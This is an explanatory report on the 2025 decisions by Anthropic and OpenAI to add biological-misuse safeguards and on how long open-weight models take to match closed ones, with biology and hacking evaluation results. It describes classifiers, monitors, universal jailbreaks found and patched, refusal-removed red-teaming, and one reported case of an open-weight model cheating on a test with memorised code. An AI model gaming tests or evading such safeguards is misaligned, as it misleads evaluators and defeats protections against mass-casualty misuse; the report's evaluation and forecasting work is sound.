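# When open-weight AI models match the systems given elevated biological safeguards in 2025

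## What did Anthropic and OpenAI decide in 2025, and why do downloadable models matter?

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from much published science, including biology. Knowledge that helps a student fix a failed experiment could also help someone grow a dangerous virus. For some years the leading developers tested their models for this risk and concluded each time that ordinary safeguards were enough. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer conclude that. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological misuse than any of its earlier models had. On 17 July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on its own.

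Both sets of protections work only while the company runs the model on computers it controls. Other developers publish models that anyone can download, and those models keep improving too. The two decisions therefore raise the question of how long it takes a capability that appears in a company-controlled model to reach downloadable models, whose use nobody can police.

### Open-weight and closed models

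A trained model is a set of files containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and software uses them to turn a question into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify them. Open-weight is a looser term than open-source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private. A closed model stays on servers that belong to its developer or a partner, and users exchange text with it without ever holding the weights.

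Nearly everything a company can do about misuse happens on the server. If a user asks a closed model for help with a dangerous pathogen, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to. If it doesn't, a classifier (a second AI model that checks the traffic for forbidden content) can cut the answer off before the user sees it. Staff can notice that the same person has kept returning to the subject for weeks and close the account. When somebody finds a way around all these safeguards, the company can fix the system for every user at once.

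Most of those safeguards disappear when the same weights run on a stranger's computer. The classifier is a separate program that the stranger doesn't have to run. The developer has no account to close and can't read the conversations. Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has them can try to remove it with further training. The developer also can't recall a release. It can take the files off its own site and publish a better-guarded version, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. A business that hosts an open-weight model can add its own filters, but they apply only to people who choose to use its service.

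Both companies account for the loss of safeguards when others obtain a model's weights. When Anthropic announced the safeguards for Opus 4, it said it was guarding the weights against theft because a thief could use the model "without deployment protections". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists releasing weights among the changes that can make an existing safeguards assessment inapplicable. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the rival. A capable open-weight release could therefore lead to weaker protections on closed models as well.

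### The thresholds

Before these launches, both companies had made voluntary written commitments to add safeguards once a model reached a specified level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before the Opus 4 launch, calls its threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it has "the ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

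A model over that line must have the protections of AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two kinds: deployment measures that make the model harder to misuse, and security measures that protect its weights from theft. Strictly, CBRN-3 is the capability and ASL-3 is the set of safeguards, though Anthropic often writes of "ASL-3 capabilities".

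OpenAI's equivalent is High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI says a High model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A High model needs strong safeguards before release. The level above High is Critical, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could complete the engineering of a threat without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment.

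A model that only recites a textbook gives a novice no counterfactual help, because the novice could read the textbook instead. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with a model than with other tools, such as web search. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic against those available in 2023. Because both baselines are fixed, a model does not become less of a concern under either definition just because other AI models have caught up with it.

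### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

A parent who wants to know whether a child could swim across a lake can start with a quick rule-out test in the shallow end. If the child cannot stay afloat for ten seconds, the parent knows the child could not make the crossing and does not need to test it on the lake. If the child floats comfortably for a minute, the parent has learned little, since plenty of children who float cannot swim a mile. To confirm that the child can cross the lake, somebody has to row alongside while the child tries it.

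Most tests for biological danger can rule it out but cannot confirm it, as Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report that accompanied the model. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory technique is unlikely to coach a novice through laboratory work, but a model that can answer them may still be unable to. Tests that can confirm danger, called rule-in tests, are more demanding and typically need human volunteers, some working with the model and some without, which makes them slow and hard to run.

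A model can do well on the easy tests without anyone having established whether it could do the dangerous task. Claude Opus 4 was in this position. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat a model as though it had crossed the threshold unless the company could show that it was sufficiently far below it.

### Claude Opus 4

The test closest to a rule-in was a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, both plus or minus 13 points.

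Anthropic set marks for this trial and for its automated tests. The table shows the ones that bore on ASL-3.

| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control score: acceptable; 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50%: ruled out; above 80%: ruled in | 83%, best of five attempts |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72%, counting success in any of five attempts |
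| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | At least expert level on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | Better than experts on 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Human level or better on three |
| Designing DNA orders that get past a supplier's safety screening | Complete success for at least one pathogen | No complete success |

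The results were mixed. On the first virology task, Opus 4 scored above the mark for ruling the capability in. On the weapons questions, it fell well short and did slightly worse than Anthropic's older models, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The planning trial came out just under the "acceptable" line, but with so few participants and so wide a spread, Anthropic judged the result too close to the line to exclude the danger. No group could have reached the fivefold mark, since five times 25% is more than 100%. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail.

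Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning the model as an adversary might. They reported that it substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of making a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

People using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, achieved 1.70 times the control score, and the model did markedly worse than Opus 4 on the long virology tasks. Anthropic could rule out the capability for Sonnet 4, so it released the model under the older ASL-2 standard. It could not rule out the capability for Opus 4, but its announcement said that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protection and might remove or adjust the protections if further testing cleared the model. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch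 AI, quoted Anthropic's description of the step as a "precautionary and provisional action" and questioned whether the tests supported even that. Anthropic later gave the same account, saying that better scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training.

Anthropic's new deployment measures used classifiers to check what users typed and what the model wrote in real time, and to block a narrow class of harmful weapons-related content. The main target was the universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards that works repeatedly across a long chain of questions. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It added offline monitoring and a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and it expected to find new jailbreaks and fix them as they came. It also put more than 100 security controls around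 the weights. Some were routine, such as requiring two people to authorise access. Another capped the rate at which data could leave the company's secure systems. Because the model files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them all out, which would give staff a chance to notice.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the tests in the table, recurs throughout the evidence on open-weight models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it to measure the practical troubleshooting that virologists learn when experiments go wrong in the lab. It has 322 questions, many combining text with an image. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work.

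In the version Anthropic used, each question lists several statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect ones. If a question had five statements, for example, random guessing would succeed about once in 32 attempts. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, and that figure became the usual human baseline for judging models.

The VCT did not determine Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2 three months earlier, already scored above the experts, and Opus 4 did only slightly better. Anthropic called the test saturated, meaning it no longer separated worrying models from the rest. Beating the virologists on the VCT is therefore easier than matching Opus 4 across the whole set of tests.

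Scores from different reports are also hard to compare because the test exists in more than one form. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 279 questions as the full count. Its developers dropped the 172 that need an image, leaving 107, on which experts averaged 21.1%. OpenAI has used a set of 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which the average human score is 40%. A score of 45% on that set is a very different result from 45% on Anthropic's version.

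### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI based its decision on less dramatic numbers. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares most biology results with human scores rather than pass marks, and on several tests the agent scored about the same as o3, the company's previous reasoning model.

On the 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. On a set of questions about tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing the work), every model tested beat 63%, the 80th percentile among experts with doctorates, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

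SecureBio's own staff tried a version of the agent with refusals removed. They picked 15 VCT questions that o3 usually failed and 10 as controls. The agent got the controls right and failed the hard ones, as o3 had. It did better than o3 where searching the literature helped, correctly answering four of ten very difficult biology questions that depended on finding particular publications, against an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the agent and saw substantial potential for uplift, especially for graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

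OpenAI also ran a trial with novices, but it tested something different from Anthropic's. Participants took one-hour quizzes about producing two known biological agents, with or without a pre-release version of OpenAI's product that had safeguards in place. Average scores were 44.7% without the product and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% and 36.9% on the other. The trial could detect only a large effect, and it found none. The results offer some reassurance about the product with safeguards but very little evidence about what the same model could do without them.

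OpenAI explained the High classification by pointing to accumulated gains. Its earlier models were already on the cusp, and a series of gains that each looked minor could carry a model over the threshold without any single test marking the moment. The company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was taking a precautionary approach. Fortune (2025) left out this uncertainty and reported that the classification meant the agent could give novices meaningful help. NTI's *Risky Business* comes closer to OpenAI's position, describing a belief that there was a risk of such help.

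OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable instructions on dual-use topics, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. It also added two monitors that cover all of the agent's traffic. The first is a fast classifier that sends anything related to biology to the second, a slower reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the answer. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous ones. As a further safeguard, human reviewers can ban accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

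Bans matter in this scheme because OpenAI's specialists concluded that a would-be attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, long enough for somebody to notice. Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. If the weights had been public, those patches could not have reached the copies already in circulation. OpenAI disclosed less about how it protects the weights themselves, and the review *ChatGPT Agent* faulted it for not stating whether its security met its own High standard.

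### How the companies have classified later models

OpenAI also treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its next flagship family, GPT-5, as High in biology and chemistry, and again wrote that it lacked definitive evidence.

Anthropic has since changed its categories. Under version 3.0 of its scaling policy, published on 24 February 2026, it judges models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic 2026). The lower one, CB-1, is close to the old CBRN-3 without the nuclear and radiological parts. *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's policy, reports that CB-1 still covers help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but only for weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters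 off*, CB-2 once covered AI that could "significantly help" people make them, but Anthropic has narrowed it to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it offers directly only to vetted customers, has CB-1 capabilities and could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is a stronger claim than any it made about Opus 4, for which it had only been unable to rule out such capabilities. It placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that this placement depended mostly on sessions in which people worked with the model and saw it fail to supply expert-level ideas and strategic judgement.

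The largest models are no longer the only ones that reach the lower threshold. In 2025 Anthropic could still conclude that Sonnet 4, the cheaper model of its generation, was below it. Anthropic (2026) now treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is faster and cheaper than the company's current Opus model, as having CB-1 capabilities.

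## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

Most estimates published since late 2025 put open-weight models three to ten months behind closed ones. The estimates differ partly because the lag varies by type of task, and much of the remaining difference comes from how researchers measure it.

### Lag and score gap

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. They can measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones as a lag or as a score gap. The lag is the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same date. When scores are rising faster, the same lag corresponds to a larger score gap.

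The lag in months and the gap in scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose closed models gain one point a month for a year, and in January the best one scores 60 while the best open-weight model scores 54. Closed models reached 54 six months earlier, so the lag is six months and the score gap is 6 points. Closed models then start gaining three points a month. By the following January, the best closed model scores 96 and the best open-weight model scores 84. Closed models reached 84 four months earlier, so the lag has fallen from six months to four, while the score gap has doubled to 12 points.

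We can forecast when open-weight models will match a closed model by adding their lag in months to its release date, but we can't get a date from a 12-point difference in scores.

### How Epoch AI derives a lag

A single benchmark is a poor measure of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because the best models soon answer nearly everything on it correctly and few benchmarks have results for every important model. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Examiners can rank pupils who sat different exams if enough of them sat more than one, because the overlapping results show which exams were harder and how to adjust the marks. Similarly, Epoch AI fits a statistical model that estimates each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce the recorded scores.

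The index's units are arbitrary, with the scale set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. New results can shift the scores of old models. The version of R1 that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 139.6 in the data Epoch AI published in October 2025 and 142.2 in its May 2026 data. Scores are therefore comparable only within one edition of the index.

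The best score on the index has also risen faster in recent years. Epoch AI finds that it has climbed by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without that ability have improved by 6 points a year. A constant six-month lag would produce a gap of 3 points at the slower pace and 7 points at the faster one.

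In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model had trailed the best closed one by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May. The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model comes out.

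The measured lag depends on the date it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If these were the only closed models compared, counting from GPT-5's release would give a lag of more than eight months, while Epoch AI's rule would give five months. The rule would count from the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the last day on which the best closed model was no better than Kimi K2.6.

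The "not significantly better" criterion can shorten the measured lag further. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores many times, each time on a random resample of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. Kimi K2.6 might therefore count as level with Gemini 3 Pro despite its lower score. This is more likely when evidence is limited, because the scores then have wider margins of error. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The score gap fits the longer figure better, because closed models gain 14 points a year and so take about seven months to gain 8 points.

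The lag is harder to measure for closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet, since nobody knows how long matching them will take. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate left out scores that only closed models had reached. Epoch plotted the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines across the range of scores both had reached. The average lag was 3.5 months (rounded down to three in the headline), with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

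GPT-5's score was among those left out of the average. By exact scores, open-weight models did not pass it until Kimi K2.6 came out, more than eight months after GPT-5. Leaving out scores that open-weight models have not yet matched tends to lower the average wait, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. But Epoch AI also noted that it had too few results to score several new open-weight models, which probably made the gap at the time look larger than it was.

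Epoch AI's May 2026 method better accounts for closed models that no open-weight model has matched. Such a model adds no completed wait to the average, but each day it remains unmatched lengthens the recorded lag. The result is still the age of the closed capability that open-weight models have just reached, and today's best closed model could stay unmatched for longer or shorter than that. Because the two methods differ, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

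### The estimates since 2024

Epoch AI's first report on the question, in 2024, found that the best open-weight models had matched closed ones about one year later. The main example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Both figures come from outside data rather than AISI's own testing. The four-month figure is based on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The version AISI used combines eight tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability. The eight-month figure is based on data from the research organisation METR, which measures the length of task a model can complete half the time,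 defined by how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI calls this figure an upper bound.

AISI suggests two explanations for the difference. Developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily to well-known benchmarks, like those in the Artificial Analysis index. Open-weight models may also struggle more with long, multi-step tasks, which METR's tests emphasise.

A tracker called *How far behind is open-source AI?* follows the same company's index into 2026. It pairs each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest closed model at the same level. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

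| Date | Source | Measure | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, reported by TIME | General performance | Time for the best open-weight model to match a closed one | About 1 year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | Average over scores both kinds had reached, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| December 2025 | AISI | Artificial Analysis index | Time until an open-weight model matched each leading closed one | 4 months |
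| December 2025 | AISI | METR task length | Same | Up to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Daily comparison, near-ties count as caught up | 4 months (8 points) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | Daily comparison, higher score required | 6 months |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index | Time since the earliest closed model at the same level | 3.4 months |

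At the top of the table, the one-year figure comes from a report written during a long wait for an open-weight model to catch up, while the three-month figure is an average over several years, so the difference between them doesn't show that the gap shrank. The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023, so it includes the wait for an open-weight match to GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at about 14 months in the same analysis. It also includes the summer of 2024, when the gap nearly vanished because Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out only a month earlier.

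According to AISI, the lag shrank over the year and a half up to January 2025, when DeepSeek released the original R1, but the trend since then is unclear because it depends on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024 and has since fallen to between two and three and a half months.

Open-weight models compared less well with closed ones in 2025 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models have to solve by writing code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025, had still not caught up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 eleven months after its preview version appeared. On the ECI, however, the same R1 is less than a point below o1, well within the margin of error.

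### Public and private benchmarks

WeirdML keeps its tasks private, which may explain part of that disagreement. Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. Either way, the score rises by more than the underlying ability. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low, since evidence suggests that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than their public results would predict. Its other reason is that closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, which then have no public score.

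In 2026, researchers measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark they set a series of marks, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first passing a mark and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on its release on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, the recent lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. On both sets, the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

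This result has several weak points. Few benchmarks test every model, so each mark required a judgement about whether an untested model would have passed it sooner. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which would make the private lag look too long if it raised closed models' scores. The public and private sets also test different skills. All three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests were private, so if open models were particularly weak at reasoning, the result would look much like an effect of the benchmarks being private.

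The way testers run the models may also make the lag look longer than it is. People with a private benchmark don't want to send their questions to a developer that might keep them, so they often run Chinese open-weight models through other hosting companies that promise not to store data. A host can make mistakes in setting up a model that make its answers slightly worse without anyone noticing. That would lower the scores of open-weight models, especially on private benchmarks. Testers can run the same model on several hosts and compare the answers, but small losses are hard to rule out.

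The cause of the longer private lag matters for biological risk. If the cause is poor hosting, the shorter public figure is closer to the truth, because someone who downloads the weights and runs them properly gets the full capability. If it is training on known tests, the longer figure is the better guide, because practical laboratory problems are not benchmark questions. The researchers who made the comparison lean towards the second explanation and suspect that the lag on real work is even longer, though they call this speculation. Until someone separates the two effects, a forecast based on four months alone is probably too early, and ten months is a reasonable upper end for general capability.

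### Hacking tests

Several groups have measured the lag for one dangerous capability, breaking into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, reports a lag of four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how a piece of software functions. They range from tasks a data analyst could do to tasks that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months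 older.

The upper figure comes from simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", contains about 20 machines, and attacking it requires 32 steps in the right order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks, and because a model may stall either from a lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

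AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. It also ran them on servers other than their developers' own, which raises the same hosting question as before. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It adds that these tests do not support conclusions about other capabilities, including biology.

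Other groups working with different material got similar figures. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found open-weight models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The length of task the best models could handle had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so at any given time the best open-weight model could manage tasks roughly half as long as the best closed one could.

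In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months on a separate version of its index for hacking. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, also gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning from photographs about how to assemble IKEA furniture. The lags found so far for specialised skills are somewhat longer than the four months on the general index and close to the six months under its stricter rule.

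### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own service and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

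| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control over what the target runs | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones", complete attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code and measures how far it can turn each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 made progress on many of the 41 flaws but never reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code an attacker chooses. On the simulated network, it was well behind on average but completed the whole attack once. For misuse, that single success may matter more than the average, because an attacker can try again. AISI estimated that a full-length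 attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean success against a well-protected company.

The two institutes did not convert these score gaps into months. They called the assessment preliminary because how Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. They switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards for the comparison, so the figures reflect what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

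### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench and counted 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. On that measure, an open-weight model almost matched one of the two April models about four months later, which gives an early answer to AISI's question about the April jumps.

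Z.ai's own results differ again, partly because it compared GLM-5.3 with the newer Claude Mythos 5. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, which taken alone would suggest that the lag had disappeared. But on ExploitBench, where a model has to exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In the six-hour ExploitGym test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Both companies have a commercial interest in how these comparisons come out.

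Irregular, a security company with no competing model of its own, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

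In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot a planted flaw by comparison, without the skill that the test is meant to measure. This can happen even when the test questions are secret, if the material behind them is public. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code in this way too, so memorisation alone doesn't show that the lag is longer than it looks.

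## What dates follow from the 2025 decisions and the measured lags?

The simplest forecast adds a lag to a release date:

matching date = release date of the reference model + lag

The two reference models are Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025, and ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025. With a lag of four months, open-weight models would match them on 22 September and 17 November 2025, respectively. The accuracy of these dates depends on four assumptions.

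### What the formula assumes

A lag measured on past models applies to the next one only if lags are stable, and they have varied a great deal. Llama 3.1 405B, which matched both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, came out about 16 months after GPT-4 and little more than two months after GPT-4o.

A lag measured on general benchmarks gives the right date only if it also holds in biology. Epoch AI describes specialised versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and hacking, but none for biology. Researchers can therefore use the index to measure the lag in hacking, but not in the biological capability that worried Anthropic and OpenAI.

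The dates also depend on whether companies that build strong enough models publish the weights. The Chinese company Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but it offers Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, only as a hosted service. That model scores 153.6 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and no open-weight model scored higher until Kimi K3, about two months later.

Finally, the formula assumes that no other closed model reached the reference model's level first. If one did, open-weight developers have had longer to catch up, and the match should come sooner than the formula predicts. A longer lag in biology, or a decision to withhold weights, would delay it.

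### The projected dates

The table applies the formula to six lags, from the shortest general estimate to a deliberately slow case.

| Lag | Basis | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Average on the ECI, October 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| 4 months | Average on the ECI, May 2026 | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| 8 months | Upper bound from METR's task lengths | January 2026 | March 2026 |
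| 12 months | General estimate from 2024 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| 16 months | Wait for an open-weight match to GPT-4 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| 22 months | Deliberately slow case | March 2027 | May 2027 |

All of these dates except the two in 2027 will have passed by December 2026. The latest of those is 17 November 2026, the 16-month date for ChatGPT Agent. The lag would have to be longer than 19 months for Opus 4 to remain unmatched at the end of 2026, and longer than 17 months for ChatGPT Agent.

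Nearly all the uncertainty in these dates comes from the lag. Choosing a different lag can move a date by 19 months, while choosing the other reference model moves it by only eight weeks.

### From a single lag to a probability

A single lag gives a single date and hides how uncertain that date is. To get a probability, a forecaster can use a range of possible lags instead. The chance of a match by a given date is the chance that the lag is no longer than the time from the release to that date:

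P(match by date D) = P(lag ≤ D − release date)

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. This interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and the wait for any one model can be much shorter or, as with GPT-4, much longer. The upper end therefore can't be used to conclude that an open-weight model had about a 95% chance of matching Opus 4 by the end of October 2025.

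The individual waits, which can be calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, are a better guide. Each wait is the time between a closed model setting a new record on the index and an open-weight model scoring higher. Seven open-weight releases ended all 15 completed waits between GPT-4 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Open-weight release | Closed record-holders it passed | Wait in months |
|---|---|---|
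| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 16.3, 4.8, 3.4, 2.3 |
| Phi-4, December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | o1-mini | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, July 2025 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2, 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | o3, o3-pro | 9.4, 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 8.4, 6.4 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.2, 7.5, 5.7 |

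For the waits that ended with Kimi K3, the end date is 27 July, Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The median of all 15 waits is 6.4 months, close to the six-month average Epoch AI found when it required the open-weight model to score higher.

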